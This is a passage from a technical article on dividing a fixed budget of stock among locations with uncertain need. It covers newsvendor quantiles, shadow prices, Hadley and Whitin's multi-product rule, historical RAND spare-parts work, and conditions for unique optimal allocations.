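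A planner can therefore compare λ with the cost of another unit. Suppose a missing unit does $1,000 worth of harm and a new unit costs $100. With 250 units, λ is $159, so the planner should buy more. λ falls to $100 at 264 units, and the planner should stop there. The 14 extra units cost about $1,410 and reduce expected harm by about $1,800. If new units cost $200 each, the planner should buy none, and would have done better to buy only 242 originally.

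When the planner can buy any number of units at $100 each, K is no longer fixed and λ equals the purchase price. Each town is then a separate newsvendor problem with a level of 0.9, and the towns get 113 and 151 units whether or not the same planner supplies both. They compete for stock only when the planner can't buy enough to bring λ down to the purchase price.

Putting a dollar figure on a missing ventilator is hard, and some planners will refuse to do it, but they can still use the shared level τ. One more unit of stock meets an extra 1 − τ units of need on average, so meeting one more unit of need takes 1/(1 − τ) units of stock. If a unit costs $100, each additional unit of need met costs about $119 with a budget of 150 units and about $630 with a budget of 250 units. The planner can compare these figures with what the same money would achieve elsewhere. The choice of L doesn't affect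 how to divide a given budget, but deciding how large the budget should be requires a judgement of this kind.

If several resources are scarce, such as money and storage space, each has its own price. *Robust knapsack ordering for a partially-informed newsvendor with budget constraint* (2023) computes each price as the expected net benefit of one more unit of that resource.

More than one price can fit the same allocation when a forecast has gaps. The clinic with 8 ventilators would keep exactly 8 at any price between 0.1L and 0.4L, because the eighth is worth 0.4L and a ninth would be worth 0.1L. *Characterizing Shadow Price via Lagrangian Multiplier for Nonsmooth Problem* (2019) shows that for convex problems of this kind every valid multiplier is an upper bound on the value of an extra unit, and suggests using the smallest. For the clinic that is 0.1L, the value of a ninth ventilator.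 The largest, 0.4L, is what the clinic would lose by giving one up.

### Why nobody can choose τ in advance

In the newsvendor problem, the probability level 1 − C/L depends only on the two costs. Two clinics with the same costs, one with a forecast need of 100 ± 10 and the other with 100 ± 40, aim for the same level, although they buy different amounts. In the budget problem, the level also depends on the forecasts.

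Suppose the planner has 250 units and new information raises the standard deviation of Town B's need from 40 to 80. The shared level falls from 0.84 to 0.71, and Town A's allocation falls from 110 to about 106. Town A's own need has not changed, but its units have become more valuable in Town B, which raises λ from 0.16L to 0.29L. A rise in Town B's expected need from 100 to 120, with the original standard deviation, would have nearly the same effect on Town A.

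By the reasoning in the 1951 paper, an agency that promises every town a 95% chance of having enough has in effect decided that the harm from a missing unit is 20 times the cost of a unit of stock. That target may be a sensible basis for requesting 282 units, but the agency can't meet it in both towns with only 250. Meeting it in Town A alone would take about 116 units and leave Town B with 134, which raises expected unmet need from 4.17 to 4.63.

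A τ of 0.16 with 150 units means that stock is short and that another unit would almost certainly help someone. A low τ is therefore a reason to increase the budget, not a sign that the planner considers poor service acceptable.

### The quantile loss

Forecasters know the newsvendor's loss in a slightly different form. Take the newsvendor's total, Cx + L·max(0, y − x), where y is the need that actually occurred. Someone who knew y in advance would have bought exactly y units and paid Cy. Subtracting this leaves the cost of having guessed wrong:

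- C(x − y) if the stock was too large, and
- (L − C)(y − x) if it was too small.

Dividing by L and writing τ for 1 − C/L gives a loss of (1 − τ)(x − y) when stock is too large and τ(y − x) when it is too small. This is the quantile loss at level τ, also called the pinball loss. The subtraction and the division don't affect which x is best, so the x with the lowest expected quantile loss is the τ quantile. At τ = 0.84, ordering 10 units too few gives a loss of 8.4 and ordering 10 too many gives a loss of 1.6, so it is better to order on the high side. At τ = 0.5, errors of equal size in either direction give the same loss, and the best choice is the median, the amount that need is equally likely to exceed or fall below.

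The quantile loss therefore measures how well a forecast would have served one buyer with particular costs. Gerding and colleagues derive it this way and note that averaging it over buyers with different costs gives some of the standard scores for epidemic forecasts.

For a planner with a fixed budget, the choice of level in the quantile loss turns out not to matter. At any level τ, each town's quantile loss equals its shortfall plus (1 − τ)(x − y), and summing over all towns gives

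total quantile loss = total unmet need + (1 − τ)(K − total need).

The planner's division of a fixed stock affects the total quantile loss only through the unmet need. Suppose Towns A and B turn out to need 100 and 170 units. Splitting 250 units into 110 for A and 140 for B leaves 30 units of need unmet, and splitting them evenly leaves 45. At a level of 0.84, the total quantile losses are 26.8 and 41.8, and the gap between them is 15 at any other level too.

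## Hadley and Whitin's problem of many products and one budget

So far, every unit has used the same amount of budget and every missing unit has done the same harm. A shop's products differ in both respects, and inventory theorists worked out the more general rule for that case. George Hadley and Thomson Whitin published the standard version in their 1963 textbook, *Analysis of Inventory Systems*. In their problem, a buyer stocks several products for a single period without knowing demand, and the products share one limited resource, such as money or shelf space.

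### The general formula

Turken and colleagues set out the problem in modern notation. For each product i,

- p_i is the selling price,
- v_i is the purchase price,
- g_i is the salvage value,
- B_i is the further cost of a lost sale, and
- s_i is the amount of the limited resource that one unit takes up.

The buyer chooses the order quantities Q_1, …, Q_n to maximise expected profit, subject to s_1Q_1 + … + s_nQ_n ≤ K, where K is the total available.

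The buyer begins by ignoring the limit and working out the newsvendor order for each product on its own. If these orders fit within K, nothing more is needed. If they don't, the buyer charges each product λ for every unit of the resource it uses, which adds λs_i to the cost of a unit of product i. The newsvendor rule with this extra cost is

F_i(Q_i) = (p_i − v_i + B_i − λs_i) / (p_i − g_i + B_i).

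Without the λs_i this is the ordinary critical ratio. The right λ is the one at which the orders use exactly K.

The formula is easier to read as the chance of running out:

1 − F_i(Q_i) = (v_i − g_i + λs_i) / (p_i − g_i + B_i).

The numerator is the newsvendor's C plus the charge for the resource. The denominator is the loss L, now written L_i because it can differ between products.

### When the probabilities should be equal

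All products have the same probability of sufficiency when they have the same value of this ratio. That happens if the leftover cost v_i − g_i, the resource use s_i and the loss L_i do not vary by product, as when a planner sends one good to many similar locations. If the planner already owns the stock, a leftover unit costs nothing extra, so v_i − g_i is zero. With s_i = 1, the formula becomes F_i = 1 − λ/L, the rule for Towns A and B.

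Very different products can also share one probability. *Robust knapsack ordering for a partially-informed newsvendor with budget constraint* writes each product's costs as percentages of its purchase price, with a mark-up m_i on units sold and a discount d_i on units left over. If money is the limited resource, s_i equals the purchase price, which then cancels:

F_i(Q_i) = (m_i − λ) / (m_i + d_i).

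Suppose a kiosk sells $2 magazines and $200 cameras, and on both it makes 50% of cost on each sale and loses 50% of cost on each leftover. If money is short and one more dollar of budget would add $0.10 of expected profit (λ = 0.1), the kiosk should order enough of each to have a 0.4 probability of meeting all demand. If shelf space is short instead, the best probability depends on each product's cost and size, and a cheap, bulky product should sell out more often than an expensive, small one.

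For a planner who already owns the stock, or has a fixed sum that must all go on stock, the general rule is

1 − F_i(x_i) = λs_i / L_i.

A location should have twice the chance of running out if each of its units uses twice as much budget, and half the chance if a missing unit there does twice the harm.

How much a difference in harm changes the best split depends on the size of the budget. Suppose that a missing unit does twice as much harm in Town B as in Town A, and that units for the two towns use the same amount of budget. With 250 units, the best split moves only from 110 for Town A and 140 for Town B to 106 and 144. With 150 units, it moves from 90 and 60 to 50 and 100. With so few units, Town A is almost certain to use every unit it gets, so a unit there is worth about 1. A unit in Town B is worth twice its probability of being used, and this value stays above 1 until Town B has 100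 units, its median need. Town A gets the remaining 50.

### A unit that uses twice the budget

The example from Gerding and colleagues had two locations whose forecasts were exponential, with scales 1 and 4. Suppose now that a unit for the second location uses two units of budget, perhaps because it has to go by air, and that K is 10. A missing unit does the same harm in both places, so L can be set to 1. The rule then requires

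exp(−x_1) = λ and exp(−x_2/4) = 2λ,

which gives x_1 = −log λ and x_2 = −4 log(2λ). The budget constraint is x_1 + 2x_2 = 10, so

−9 log λ − 8 log 2 = 10,

and λ is 0.178. The first location gets 1.73 units and the second gets 4.14. Their probabilities of sufficiency are 0.82 and 0.64, which means that the second location is twice as likely to run out (0.36 against 0.18).

The equal-probability rule would have sent 1.11 units to the first location and 4.44 to the second, giving each a 0.67 probability of meeting all its need. A small addition would then reduce expected unmet need by about 0.33 per unit in either location, but each unit costs twice as much in the second. Sending 0.1 fewer units to the second location would raise expected unmet need there by about 0.033, and spending the savings on 0.2 more units for the first would lower it there by about 0.066.

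The adjustment reduces expected unmet need by only 3%, from 1.65 to 1.60, so a planner who ignored the difference in cost would not lose much here. If a missing unit also did twice the harm in the second location, the two differences would cancel and the equal-probability allocation would be best.

### Spare parts before 1963

Gerding and colleagues write that the equal-probability solution is "often attributed" to Hadley and Whitin, and they are right to be cautious. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, posed the budget-constrained problem several years before Hadley and Whitin did, although *A Portfolio Approach to Multi-product Newsvendor Problem with Budget Constraint* (Zhang and Hua, 2012) credits Hadley and Whitin with introducing it.

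RAND's problem concerned the flyaway kit, the spare parts an air unit takes when it deploys. Karr, Geisler and Brown (1955), in *A Preferred Method for Designing a Flyaway Kit*, looked for the kit of a given weight that minimises the average number of stockouts. Karr and Geisler (1956), in *A Fruitful Application of Static Marginal Analysis*, replaced the weight limit with a fixed total cost and suggested industrial uses. They sought the package that leaves the fewest demands unmet, given a probability distribution for each item's demand. Geisler and Karr (1956), in *The Design of Military Supply Tables for Spare Parts*, did the same for the stocks of parts a unit must rely on for a set period without outside support.

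Under RAND's method of marginal analysis, the buyer repeatedly chooses the unit that prevents the most expected shortage for its cost, until the money runs out. If all units cost the same, this keeps the chance of a shortage as nearly equal as possible across items, which is the equal-probability rule. Hadley and Whitin included a shop's full set of costs and solved the problem with a Lagrange multiplier. Later papers on the constrained newsvendor usually start from their version.

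In 1976 the US Navy still ignored prices when it supplied parts to contractors who overhauled aircraft engines. Devins and Christensen (1976) examined this practice in *An Application of Static Marginal Analysis*, a thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School. The Navy sent each contractor the average past usage of every listed part, rounded up, with a minimum of one. Two of the parts were each needed about once in 50 engines, but one cost 8 cents and the other $225. For a single engine, stocking either part prevents about 0.02 expected shortages, so a dollar spent on the cheap part prevents roughly 2,800 times as many expected shortages as a dollar spent on the expensive one. When Devins and Christensen simulated the overhaul of one engine type, marginal analysis drastically reduced both stockouts and orders.

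### Small whole numbers

The formula with λ assumes that quantities are divisible. Turken and colleagues warn that when the best quantities are very small, rounding its answers can give results far from the best. Because of this problem, Hadley and Whitin offered dynamic programming as a second method.

Devins and Christensen give an example with two parts, which also shows where marginal analysis can go wrong.

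| | Part 1 | Part 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $500 | $800 |
| Loss per missing unit | $100 | $200 |
| Average demand | 3 | 2 |

Both demands follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events. The first unit of part 2 has a 0.865 chance of being needed and prevents an expected loss of $173, or 21.6 cents per dollar spent. The first unit of part 1 has a 0.950 chance and prevents $95, or 19.0 cents per dollar, so the buyer starts with part 2. The next two purchases are part 1, at 19.0 and 16.0 cents per dollar, and the fourth is part 2, at 14.8 cents. Eleven purchases, six of part 1 and five of part 2, use up the $7,000 budget exactly. No other combination within the budget has a lower expected loss.

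If the budget is cut to $6,500, the buyer has six of part 1 and four of part 2 after ten purchases, at a cost of $6,200. The eleventh purchase should be another part 2 for $800, but only $300 is left. Devins and Christensen point out that the method can stop too soon in this way, and suggest spending what remains on the best part that still fits the budget, but here neither part does. The expected loss is $20.10, while five of each part would cost exactly $6,500 and reduce it to $17.96.

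Dynamic programming finds this combination by adding one product at a time. The buyer starts with part 1 alone and lists the lowest expected loss achievable with each sum of money. Then, for each number of part 2 from zero to eight, the buyer adds the expected loss from stocking that number to the listed loss for the money left over. Buying four of part 2 leaves $3,300, which pays for six of part 1. Buying five leaves $2,500, which pays for five of part 1 and gives the lowest total expected loss. To include another product, the buyer makes a new list from these results and repeats the step.

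The lists become long when the budget is divided into small steps, and Turken and colleagues do not recommend the method for many products. A second limit makes the lists even longer, because the buyer needs an entry for every combination of the two remaining amounts. RAND's *On the computational solution of dynamic-programming processes* uses the method for a flyaway kit with limits on both weight and size.

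### Negative orders

With a very small budget, the formula with λ can fail even when the units are divisible. If the budget for the two locations with exponential forecasts is cut from 10 to 0.5, the same equations give λ = 0.511, with 0.67 units for the first location and −0.09 for the second. The planner would have to take 0.09 units from a location that has none and spend the freed budget on the first.

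The second location's allocation comes out negative here because of the difference in cost. The formula sets that location's probability of sufficiency at 1 − 2λ, which is −0.02, and no allocation can have a negative probability of being enough. Town B's allocation also came out negative when the planner had only 50 units, but that was because the bell curve, unlike an exponential forecast, gives some probability to negative need.

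The first small amount of stock in the second location is certain to be useful, but the same budget would buy twice as much for the first location, so it is worth only 0.5 per unit of budget. In the first location, a unit of budget is worth exp(−x_1), which is still 0.61 when that location has all 0.5 units. The best allocation is therefore 0.5 units to the first location and none to the second. The second location should receive nothing until the first has log 2 = 0.69 units, when a unit of budget is worth the same in both. A location with certain need always gets some stock when all units cost the same, but not necessarily when costs differ.

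Lau and Lau's *The newsstand problem* (1996) addresses these infeasible orders and extends Hadley and Whitin's result to general demand distributions. The extension is needed, for example, when demand for a product can't fall below some positive number. If a town will certainly need at least 20 units, every quantile of its need is at least 20, so the formula never allocates fewer than 20, even when the budget is too small to buy them.

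### Three sizes of budget

In *An analysis of the multi-product newsboy problem with a budget constraint* (2005), Abdel-Malek and Montanari took up Lau and Lau's observation and found that two thresholds divide the possible budgets into three regions.

- With a large budget, the buyer can afford every product's unconstrained order, and λ is zero.
- With a medium budget, the limit binds but every product still gets an order, so Hadley and Whitin's formula works as it stands.
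- With a very tight budget, the formula can give negative orders, and the buyer has to remove some products from the list.

The two locations with exponential need show all three regions once their units have prices. Suppose a unit costs $1 for the first location and $2 for the second, a missing unit does $10 of harm in either, and leftovers are worthless. In the table, the return on the last dollar is the expected harm it prevents, minus $1.

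| Budget | First location | Second location | Probabilities of sufficiency | Return on the last dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.39, 0 | $5.07 |
| $0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.50, 0 | $4.00 |
| $5.00 | 1.17 | 1.91 | 0.69, 0.38 | $2.10 |
| $10.00 | 1.73 | 4.14 | 0.82, 0.64 | $0.78 |
| $15.18 | 2.30 | 6.44 | 0.90, 0.80 | $0 |

The upper threshold is the cost of the two unconstrained orders, $15.18. A planner with $20 should leave $4.82 unspent. The lower threshold depends on what the very first dollar would return at each location, which is

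L_i(1 − F_i(0))/v_i − 1

when leftovers are worthless. This is $9 for the first location and $4 for the second. The lower threshold is therefore $0.69, the budget at which the last dollar spent on the first location also returns $4.

Abdel-Malek and Montanari rank the products by this first-dollar return and remove the lowest first. Suppose a third location has an exponential forecast of scale 2, a unit cost of $5 and a first-dollar return of $1. With a budget of $5, the formula gives the three locations 1.40, 2.84 and −0.41 units. The first two orders cost $7.07, so changing the third to zero would leave the plan over budget. The planner has to remove the third location and solve the problem again for the other two, which gives the 1.17 and 1.91 units in the table. The third location never has to be restored, because its negative order was adding money to the budget for the others. Without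 that money λ rises, which would push its order further below zero.

The third location gets nothing until the budget reaches $8.94, although it is certain to need something. This allocation minimises total unmet need, but it would be hard to explain to the people who live there.

### Finding the multiplier

For most forecasts, no formula gives λ directly, so the buyer has to find it by trial. Turken and colleagues call this very time-consuming, and much of the later literature is about ways to avoid it.

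One way is to choose a forecast for which the equation is easy. *Exact, approximate, and generic iterative models for the multi-product Newsboy problem* (2004) gives exact formulas for uniform forecasts, in which need is equally likely to fall anywhere between a_i and b_i. Every quantile is then a straight-line function of the probability, so total spending is a straight-line function of λ. When the whole budget goes on stock and a missing unit does the same harm L everywhere, the solution is

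λ/L = (Σ s_i b_i − K) / Σ s_i²(b_i − a_i),

with x_i = b_i − (λs_i/L)(b_i − a_i), as long as no λs_i exceeds L.

With the flat forecasts for Towns A and B (80 to 120 and 20 to 180), a K of 300 is just enough to send each town its expected need of 100 units if a unit for Town B uses twice as much of the budget as a unit for Town A. Then λ/L is 180/680, or 0.265. Town A gets 109.4 units and Town B gets 95.3, and the probabilities that these amounts meet the need are 0.74 and 0.47. Expected unmet need is 23.8 units, compared with 25 if each town gets 100.

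For other continuous forecasts, the same paper gives an iterative method that finds the best solution or comes close to it. The user can see the remaining error at each step and stop when it is small enough.

Nahmias and Schmidt (1984), in *An efficient heuristic for the multi‐item newsboy problem with a single constraint*, compared four approximations. The one that gives λ by direct algebra replaces the quantile function of the normal distribution with its tangent line at the median. The line is accurate for probabilities near one half and poor further out. At a probability of 0.84 it gives 0.85 standard deviations above the mean instead of 0.99, and at 0.95 it gives 1.13 instead of 1.64.

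Erlebacher (2000) also wanted formulas simple enough for managers to use. In addition to the formula that relies on similar costs and similarly shaped demand, he developed one that is exact for uniform demand and approximate for other distributions. Turken and colleagues report that this second formula was the most effective in his computational experiments, especially when capacity was large.

Zhang, Xu and Hua (2009), in *A binary solution method for the multi-product newsboy problem with budget constraint*, search directly for the multiplier λ. Total spending never rises as λ rises, so the buyer can start with a range that must contain the right λ and test the midpoint. If the orders cost too much, the right λ lies in the upper half, and otherwise it lies in the lower half. The buyer then tests the midpoint of that half. The method works for any continuous forecast and for discrete ones,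 though Turken and colleagues describe its answers for discrete demand as good approximations. Zhang and Hua's 2012 version replaces any negative probability from the formula with zero. This sets an order to zero whenever the formula would make it negative, so no separate step is needed to remove products.

Zhang and Hua also estimate that narrowing a range of 0 to 10 billion to an error of one millionth takes 37 halvings. The correct number is 54, because the calculation needs a logarithm to base 2 and they used a natural logarithm. The difference hardly matters, since each halving takes only one quantile calculation per product. A computer can run the whole search almost instantly for thousands of products, so the approximations of 1984 and 2000 are now useful mainly as rules of thumb.

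Buyers can also solve the problem with Excel's Solver, using the formulation that Abdel-Malek and Areeratchakul (2007) give in *A quadratic programming approach to the multi-product newsvendor problem with side constraints*. It covers cases where demand has a lower bound above zero. In *A Constructive Methodology to Solving the Capacitated Newsvendor Problem*, Abdel-Malek, Shan and Montanari (2020) build an approximate solution from two standard textbook models, the single-product newsvendor and the network flow model.

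### More complicated limits

A relief flight may run out of weight or of space, depending on whether it carries batteries or blankets. Since each limit has its own price, the rule for stock that the planner already owns becomes

1 − F_i(x_i) = (λ_1 s_i1 + λ_2 s_i2) / L_i,

where s_i1 and s_i2 are the weight and volume of one unit. Finding several prices at once is harder than finding one, because changing the price of weight also changes how much space the orders take up. Zhang (2012), in *Multi-tier binary solution method for multi-product newsvendor problem with multiple constraints*, extends the halving search to this case.

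Fixed delivery costs cause a deeper problem because they make the first unit sent to a location far more expensive than the second, so comparing the worth of one more unit is no longer enough. Suppose each delivery to the two locations with unit costs of $1 and $2 also costs $3. With a budget of $10, serving both leaves $4 for stock and prevents $18.84 of expected harm. Serving only the second leaves $7 and prevents $23.33, so the first location should get nothing. With $20, serving both prevents more harm ($39.74 against $35.22).

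The planner therefore has to decide which locations to serve before dividing the stock, and each added location doubles the number of possible choices. Moon and Silver, in *The multi-item newsvendor problem with a budget constraint and fixed ordering costs* (2000), solve the problem by dynamic programming and offer faster approximate methods.

Moon and Silver also consider a buyer who knows only the mean and variance of each product's demand and prepares for the least favourable distribution that fits them. A shortfall max(0, z) is half of |z| + z, and the average of |z| can't exceed the square root of the average of z². For a location with mean need μ and standard deviation σ, it follows that

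E[max(0, Y − x)] ≤ ½(√(σ² + (x − μ)²) − (x − μ)).

If all units cost the same and every missing unit does the same harm, the sum of these bounds is smallest when every location's allocation is the same number of standard deviations from its mean. This is the formula for normal forecasts, x_i = μ_i + kσ_i, so a planner who knew only the means and standard deviations of Towns A and B would still split 250 units into 110 and 140. Expected unmet need could be as high as 10.4, compared with 4.17 if both forecasts are normal.

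In Zhang and Hua's 2012 chapter, the buyer can order units of each product outright or pay a smaller reservation fee for the right to buy them once demand is known. Buying outright costs less in total than reserving and then buying, but a reserved unit uses only its fee from the budget, so a given budget can cover more possible demand. Both kinds of purchase draw on the same budget, and the halving search on λ still finds the best mix.

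Recent research uses the constrained problem to test methods that learn from data. *Prescribe-then-Select* (2025) is about choosing among decision policies according to the circumstances. In one of its two test problems, a newsvendor orders several products within a shared budget or storage space, and demand depends on information the buyer sees before ordering. Chung and colleagues' 2026 system for Sierra Leone needs only the simplest case of Hadley and Whitin's formula, because it counts every missing unit equally.

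## When the best allocation is unique, and how much need it leaves unmet

When one good goes to many locations and every missing unit counts the same, the equal-probability rule applies again. For Towns A and B, with a budget of 250, it left 4.17 units of expected unmet need. Finding that figure took a separate calculation for each town. Cheung and colleagues get the same figure from the distribution of a single imaginary total. Their method also identifies the budgets that have more than one best allocation.

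### A total that moves in lockstep

The total belongs to the imagined world in which every location is always at the same quantile of its own forecast. To build it, draw a random number U that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and let every location need its U quantile. The total is the comonotonic sum:

S^c = F_1⁻¹(U) + … + F_N⁻¹(U).

"Comonotonic" means the needs rise and fall together. If U is 0.3, each town's need equals its 30% quantile, which is 95 units for Town A and 79 for Town B, so the total S^c is 174.

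Since every need rises with U, S^c is at its 30% quantile when each location is at its own 30% quantile, for example. The quantile of S^c at any level is therefore the sum of the locations' quantiles at that level. *A tale of two allocations* (2026), a paper on dividing an insurer's capital, calls this the fundamental property of comonotonic sums. The actual total need doesn't generally have this property. For example, the 95% quantiles of Towns A and B add up to 282 units, but if their needs are independent, the 95% quantile of their total need is 268.

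The locations' quantiles at the shared level τ add up to K, so K is the τ quantile of S^c. This means τ = F_{S^c}(K), where F_{S^c} is the distribution function of S^c. With normal forecasts, S^c is also normal, and its standard deviation is the sum of the locations' standard deviations. For the two towns, S^c has mean 200 and standard deviation 50. A budget of 250 is one standard deviation above the mean, which again gives a τ of 0.84.

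### The least unmet need that any allocation can leave

Whatever the locations turn out to need, total unmet need is never negative, and it is never less than total need minus K. So for any allocation of the full budget,

max(0, Y_1 − x_1) + … + max(0, Y_N − x_N) ≥ max(0, total need − K).

In the lockstep world, the expected value of the left-hand side is the allocation's expected unmet need, which is the same as in the real world. The expected value of the right-hand side is E[max(0, S^c − K)], which does not depend on the allocation. So no allocation can have an expected unmet need below this value.

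In the lockstep world, the equal-probability allocation never leaves stock idle in one location while another runs short, so it reaches this minimum. Splitting the 250 units evenly leaves some idle in Town A whenever U is between 0.73 and 0.99, because Town A then needs fewer than its 125 units while Town B needs more.

For the two towns, the expected excess of S^c over 250 is 50 × 0.0833 = 4.17 units, as before. For the two locations with exponential forecasts of scales 1 and 4, S^c is −5 log(1 − U), which is an exponential variable with scale 5. The best allocation therefore leaves

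5 exp(−K/5)

units unmet on average, or 1.84 with a budget of 5 and 0.68 with a budget of 10. A planner can use the formula to see what a larger budget would achieve without working out any allocation.

### What correlation changes

Learning that Towns A and B share an epidemic should change a planner's split only if it changes the forecast for at least one town. Such news often changes the forecasts. If an outbreak in Town A makes one in Town B more likely, a case in A this week should raise B's forecast for next week, and with it B's allocation. Once both forecasts include everything the planner knows, any remaining correlation has no effect on the best split.

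Correlation does affect how well an oracle, who knows every need in advance, could do. An oracle leaves need unmet only when total need S exceeds the budget K, so its expected unmet need is E[max(0, S − K)]. The table gives the results for Towns A and B with 250 units.

| How the towns' needs move | Best allocation leaves | Oracle leaves | Chance that both towns have enough | Chance that total need is within 250 |
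|---|---|---|---|---|
| In lockstep | 4.17 | 4.17 | 84% | 84% |
| Independently | 4.17 | 2.25 | 71% | 89% |
| In exactly opposite directions | 4.17 | 0.59 | 68% | 95% |

When the two towns' needs rise and fall exactly together, the planner does as well as the oracle, because both towns run short at the same time and knowing the needs in advance doesn't help. When one town's need rises as the other's falls, the oracle can nearly always cover the high need with stock that the low one leaves free, and 3.57 of the planner's 4.17 units of unmet need were avoidable. A planner who could keep all the stock in a central store until the needs were known, and then deliver it instantly, would match the oracle. The gap between the planner's and the oracle's unmet need is therefore also the extra unmet need caused by having to send the stock out early.

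The gap between the best allocation and the oracle can be much larger with many locations. With five towns like A and five like B, all independent, and a budget of 1,250, the best allocation leaves 20.8 units unmet on average, five times as much as for one pair with a fifth of the budget. The oracle leaves only 0.09, because high needs in some towns are almost always offset by low needs in others.

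For the two exponential locations, suppose that the needs are independent. The probability that their total exceeds s is (4 exp(−s/4) − exp(−s))/3, and adding this up over all s above K gives the oracle's expected unmet need:

(16 exp(−K/4) − exp(−K))/3.

This is 1.53 with a budget of 5 and 0.44 with a budget of 10, compared with 1.84 and 0.68 for the best allocation. The gap is largest, at 0.32 units, when the budget is about 5.7, a little above the expected total need of 5. It shrinks to zero for very small and very large budgets.

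The oracle's expected unmet need is never more than E[max(0, S^c − K)], whatever the correlation. This follows from the same inequality, because the equal-probability allocation leaves exactly that much need unmet on average under any correlation, and an oracle does at least as well as any allocation. *A simple geometric proof that comonotonic risks have the convex-largest sum* (Kaas, Dhaene and colleagues, 2002) gives essentially this argument and traces the result to a 1979 paper by Meilijson and Nádas on critical paths, the chains of tasks that determine how long a project takes.

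At the other extreme, needs are mutually exclusive, so at most one location ever needs anything. This is possible only if the locations' probabilities of needing something add up to no more than 1. *Sharp convex bounds on the aggregate sums* (2016) shows that mutually exclusive needs then give the smallest expected excess of total need over any budget. Suppose two relief depots each need 0 or 10 tents with equal probability, and the planner has 10 tents. If exactly one of the depots needs tents each time, the oracle leaves nothing unmet. If the depots' needs are independent, both need tents a quarter of the time, and the oracle leaves 2.5 unmet on average. If they always need tents together, it leaves an average of 5 unmet.

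Unless needs rise and fall perfectly together, τ is not the probability that the budget covers total need. With 250 units, that probability is higher than τ, as the last column of the table shows. With 150 units, it is lower. τ is 0.16, but independent towns have only an 11% chance of needing 150 units or fewer in total. Kaas and colleagues point out that such a reversal always occurs at some budget. S^c and the real total have the same mean, so neither can have the higher quantile at every level.

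### Forecasts with flat stretches

The two-depot example also has more than one best allocation. If the first depot gets x tents and the second gets 10 − x, expected unmet need is ½(10 − x) + ½x, which is 5 for every x from 0 to 10. Each tent has a 50% chance of being useful at either depot, so moving one doesn't change expected unmet need. Chen, Deelstra and colleagues (2014) use this example with needs of 0 or 1 in *On an optimization problem related to static super-replicating strategies*.

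The cause is a flat stretch in the forecast distribution. Between 0 and 10 tents, an extra tent does not change a depot's chance of having enough, because need never falls strictly between those values. When the distribution is flat at probability p, it has two p-quantiles. The lower quantile, F_i⁻¹(p), is the smallest amount whose probability of being enough is at least p. The upper quantile, F_i⁻¹⁺(p), is the point at which that probability first rises above p. For the clinic that will need 4, 6, 8 or 10 ventilators, the lower and upper quantiles at 0.6 are 6 and 8. At 0.7 both are 8, so the 0.7 quantile is 8.

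Cheung and colleagues use these two quantiles to describe every best allocation. Let p = F_{S^c}(K). If K is between the least and greatest possible values of S^c, an allocation is optimal if and only if

F_i⁻¹(p) ≤ x_i ≤ F_i⁻¹⁺(p) for every location i, and x_1 + … + x_N = K.

In the lockstep world, each location's need is at most its lower quantile when U is p or less, and at least its upper quantile when U is greater. So whenever each location's stock lies between its two quantiles, every location has enough if U is p or less, and none has stock to spare if U is greater.

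The table shows this for the clinic and the one that might need 16 ventilators, assuming the second otherwise needs exactly 6. If their needs move in lockstep, their total need is 10, 12, 24 or 26.

| Budget | F_{S^c}(K) | First clinic | Second clinic | Expected unmet need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 2 to 4 | 6 to 4 | 8.6 |
| 11 | 0.2 | 5 | 6 | 5.8 |
| 12 | 0.6 | 6 | 6 | 5.0 |
| 15 | 0.6 | 6 to 8 | 9 to 7 | 3.8 |
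| 24 | 0.9 | 8 | 16 | 0.2 |
| 30 | 1 | 10 to 14 | 20 to 16 | 0 |

Both clinics have a flat stretch at 0.6. With 15 ventilators, three remain after each clinic gets 6, and each of the three is worth 0.4 at either clinic, except that the first clinic can take at most two of them because a ninth ventilator there is worth only 0.1.

With 11 ventilators the best allocation is unique, although the first clinic has a flat stretch from 4 to 6 at the level 0.2. The second clinic has no flat stretch at that level, so it must get exactly 6, which leaves 5 for the first. Whenever only one location has a flat stretch at the relevant level, the other locations' allocations are fixed and that location gets the rest.

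With 12 ventilators, both clinics have a flat stretch at 0.6, but the budget is just enough to bring each to its lower quantile. The allocation is unique because giving either clinic more would leave the other below its lower quantile. It is also unique when the budget equals the sum of the upper quantiles.

The best allocation is unique unless two or more locations have a flat stretch at the level F_{S^c}(K) and the budget is strictly between the sums of the lower and upper quantiles at that level. In that case there are infinitely many best allocations. The best allocation is always unique if every F_i rises strictly throughout the range where need can fall, as with normal and exponential forecasts, because the lower and upper quantiles then coincide at every level.

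The case with 11 ventilators also shows that the equal-probability rule needs restating when a forecast has a lump of probability at a single value. The only best split gives the first clinic a 0.2 chance of having enough and the second a 0.6 chance. No amount gives the second clinic a 0.2 chance, because its probability jumps from 0 to 0.6 at 6 ventilators. The locations share a quantile level, which guarantees the same probability of having enough only when the forecasts have no such jumps. Chen and colleagues state as a theorem that the best allocations are those with F_i(x_i) = F_{S^c}(K) at every location. No split of 11 ventilators between these clinics meets that condition, so the theorem fails here. Their alternative form, which uses quantiles, covers the case.

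Ties are common in practice because many forecasts are lists of scenarios. Suppose each clinic's forecast consists of 100 equally likely needs, all different. Each clinic's cumulative distribution is then flat at 0.01, 0.02 and so on, and nearly every budget has more than one best allocation. These allocations usually differ little, since neighbouring scenarios are close together, but software still needs a convention for choosing one.

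A tie also lets the planner pursue a second goal without raising expected unmet need. With 15 ventilators, giving the first clinic 8 instead of 6 cuts its chance of running out from 0.4 to 0.1, and the second clinic's chance stays at 0.4. Minimising the number of clinics that run out was a bad objective on its own, but it is harmless as a tie-breaker. The planner with 10 tents could instead try to avoid the worst outcome. If needs at the two depots are independent, sending all the tents to one depot leaves 10 people without tents half the time. Sending 5 to each reduces this to a quarter of the time, though 5 people go without half the time. Correlation can therefore matter when choosing between tied splits, although it doesn't affect the expected total.

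### When the shared level is not unique

When forecasts give a single level of need positive probability, τ can be undetermined even though the allocation is unique. With 12 ventilators, each clinic should get 6, which is its lower quantile for every τ above 0.2 and up to 0.6. Any shadow price between 0.4L and 0.8L also gives this allocation.

More than one value of τ can fit the same budget only if every location has a lump that covers the same range of levels. Gerding and colleagues overstate this when they write that a lump in any one of the forecasts is enough to leave τ undetermined for some budgets. If the second clinic had an exponential forecast instead, its quantile would rise with every increase in τ. The sum of the quantiles would rise too, so no two values of τ could fit the same budget.

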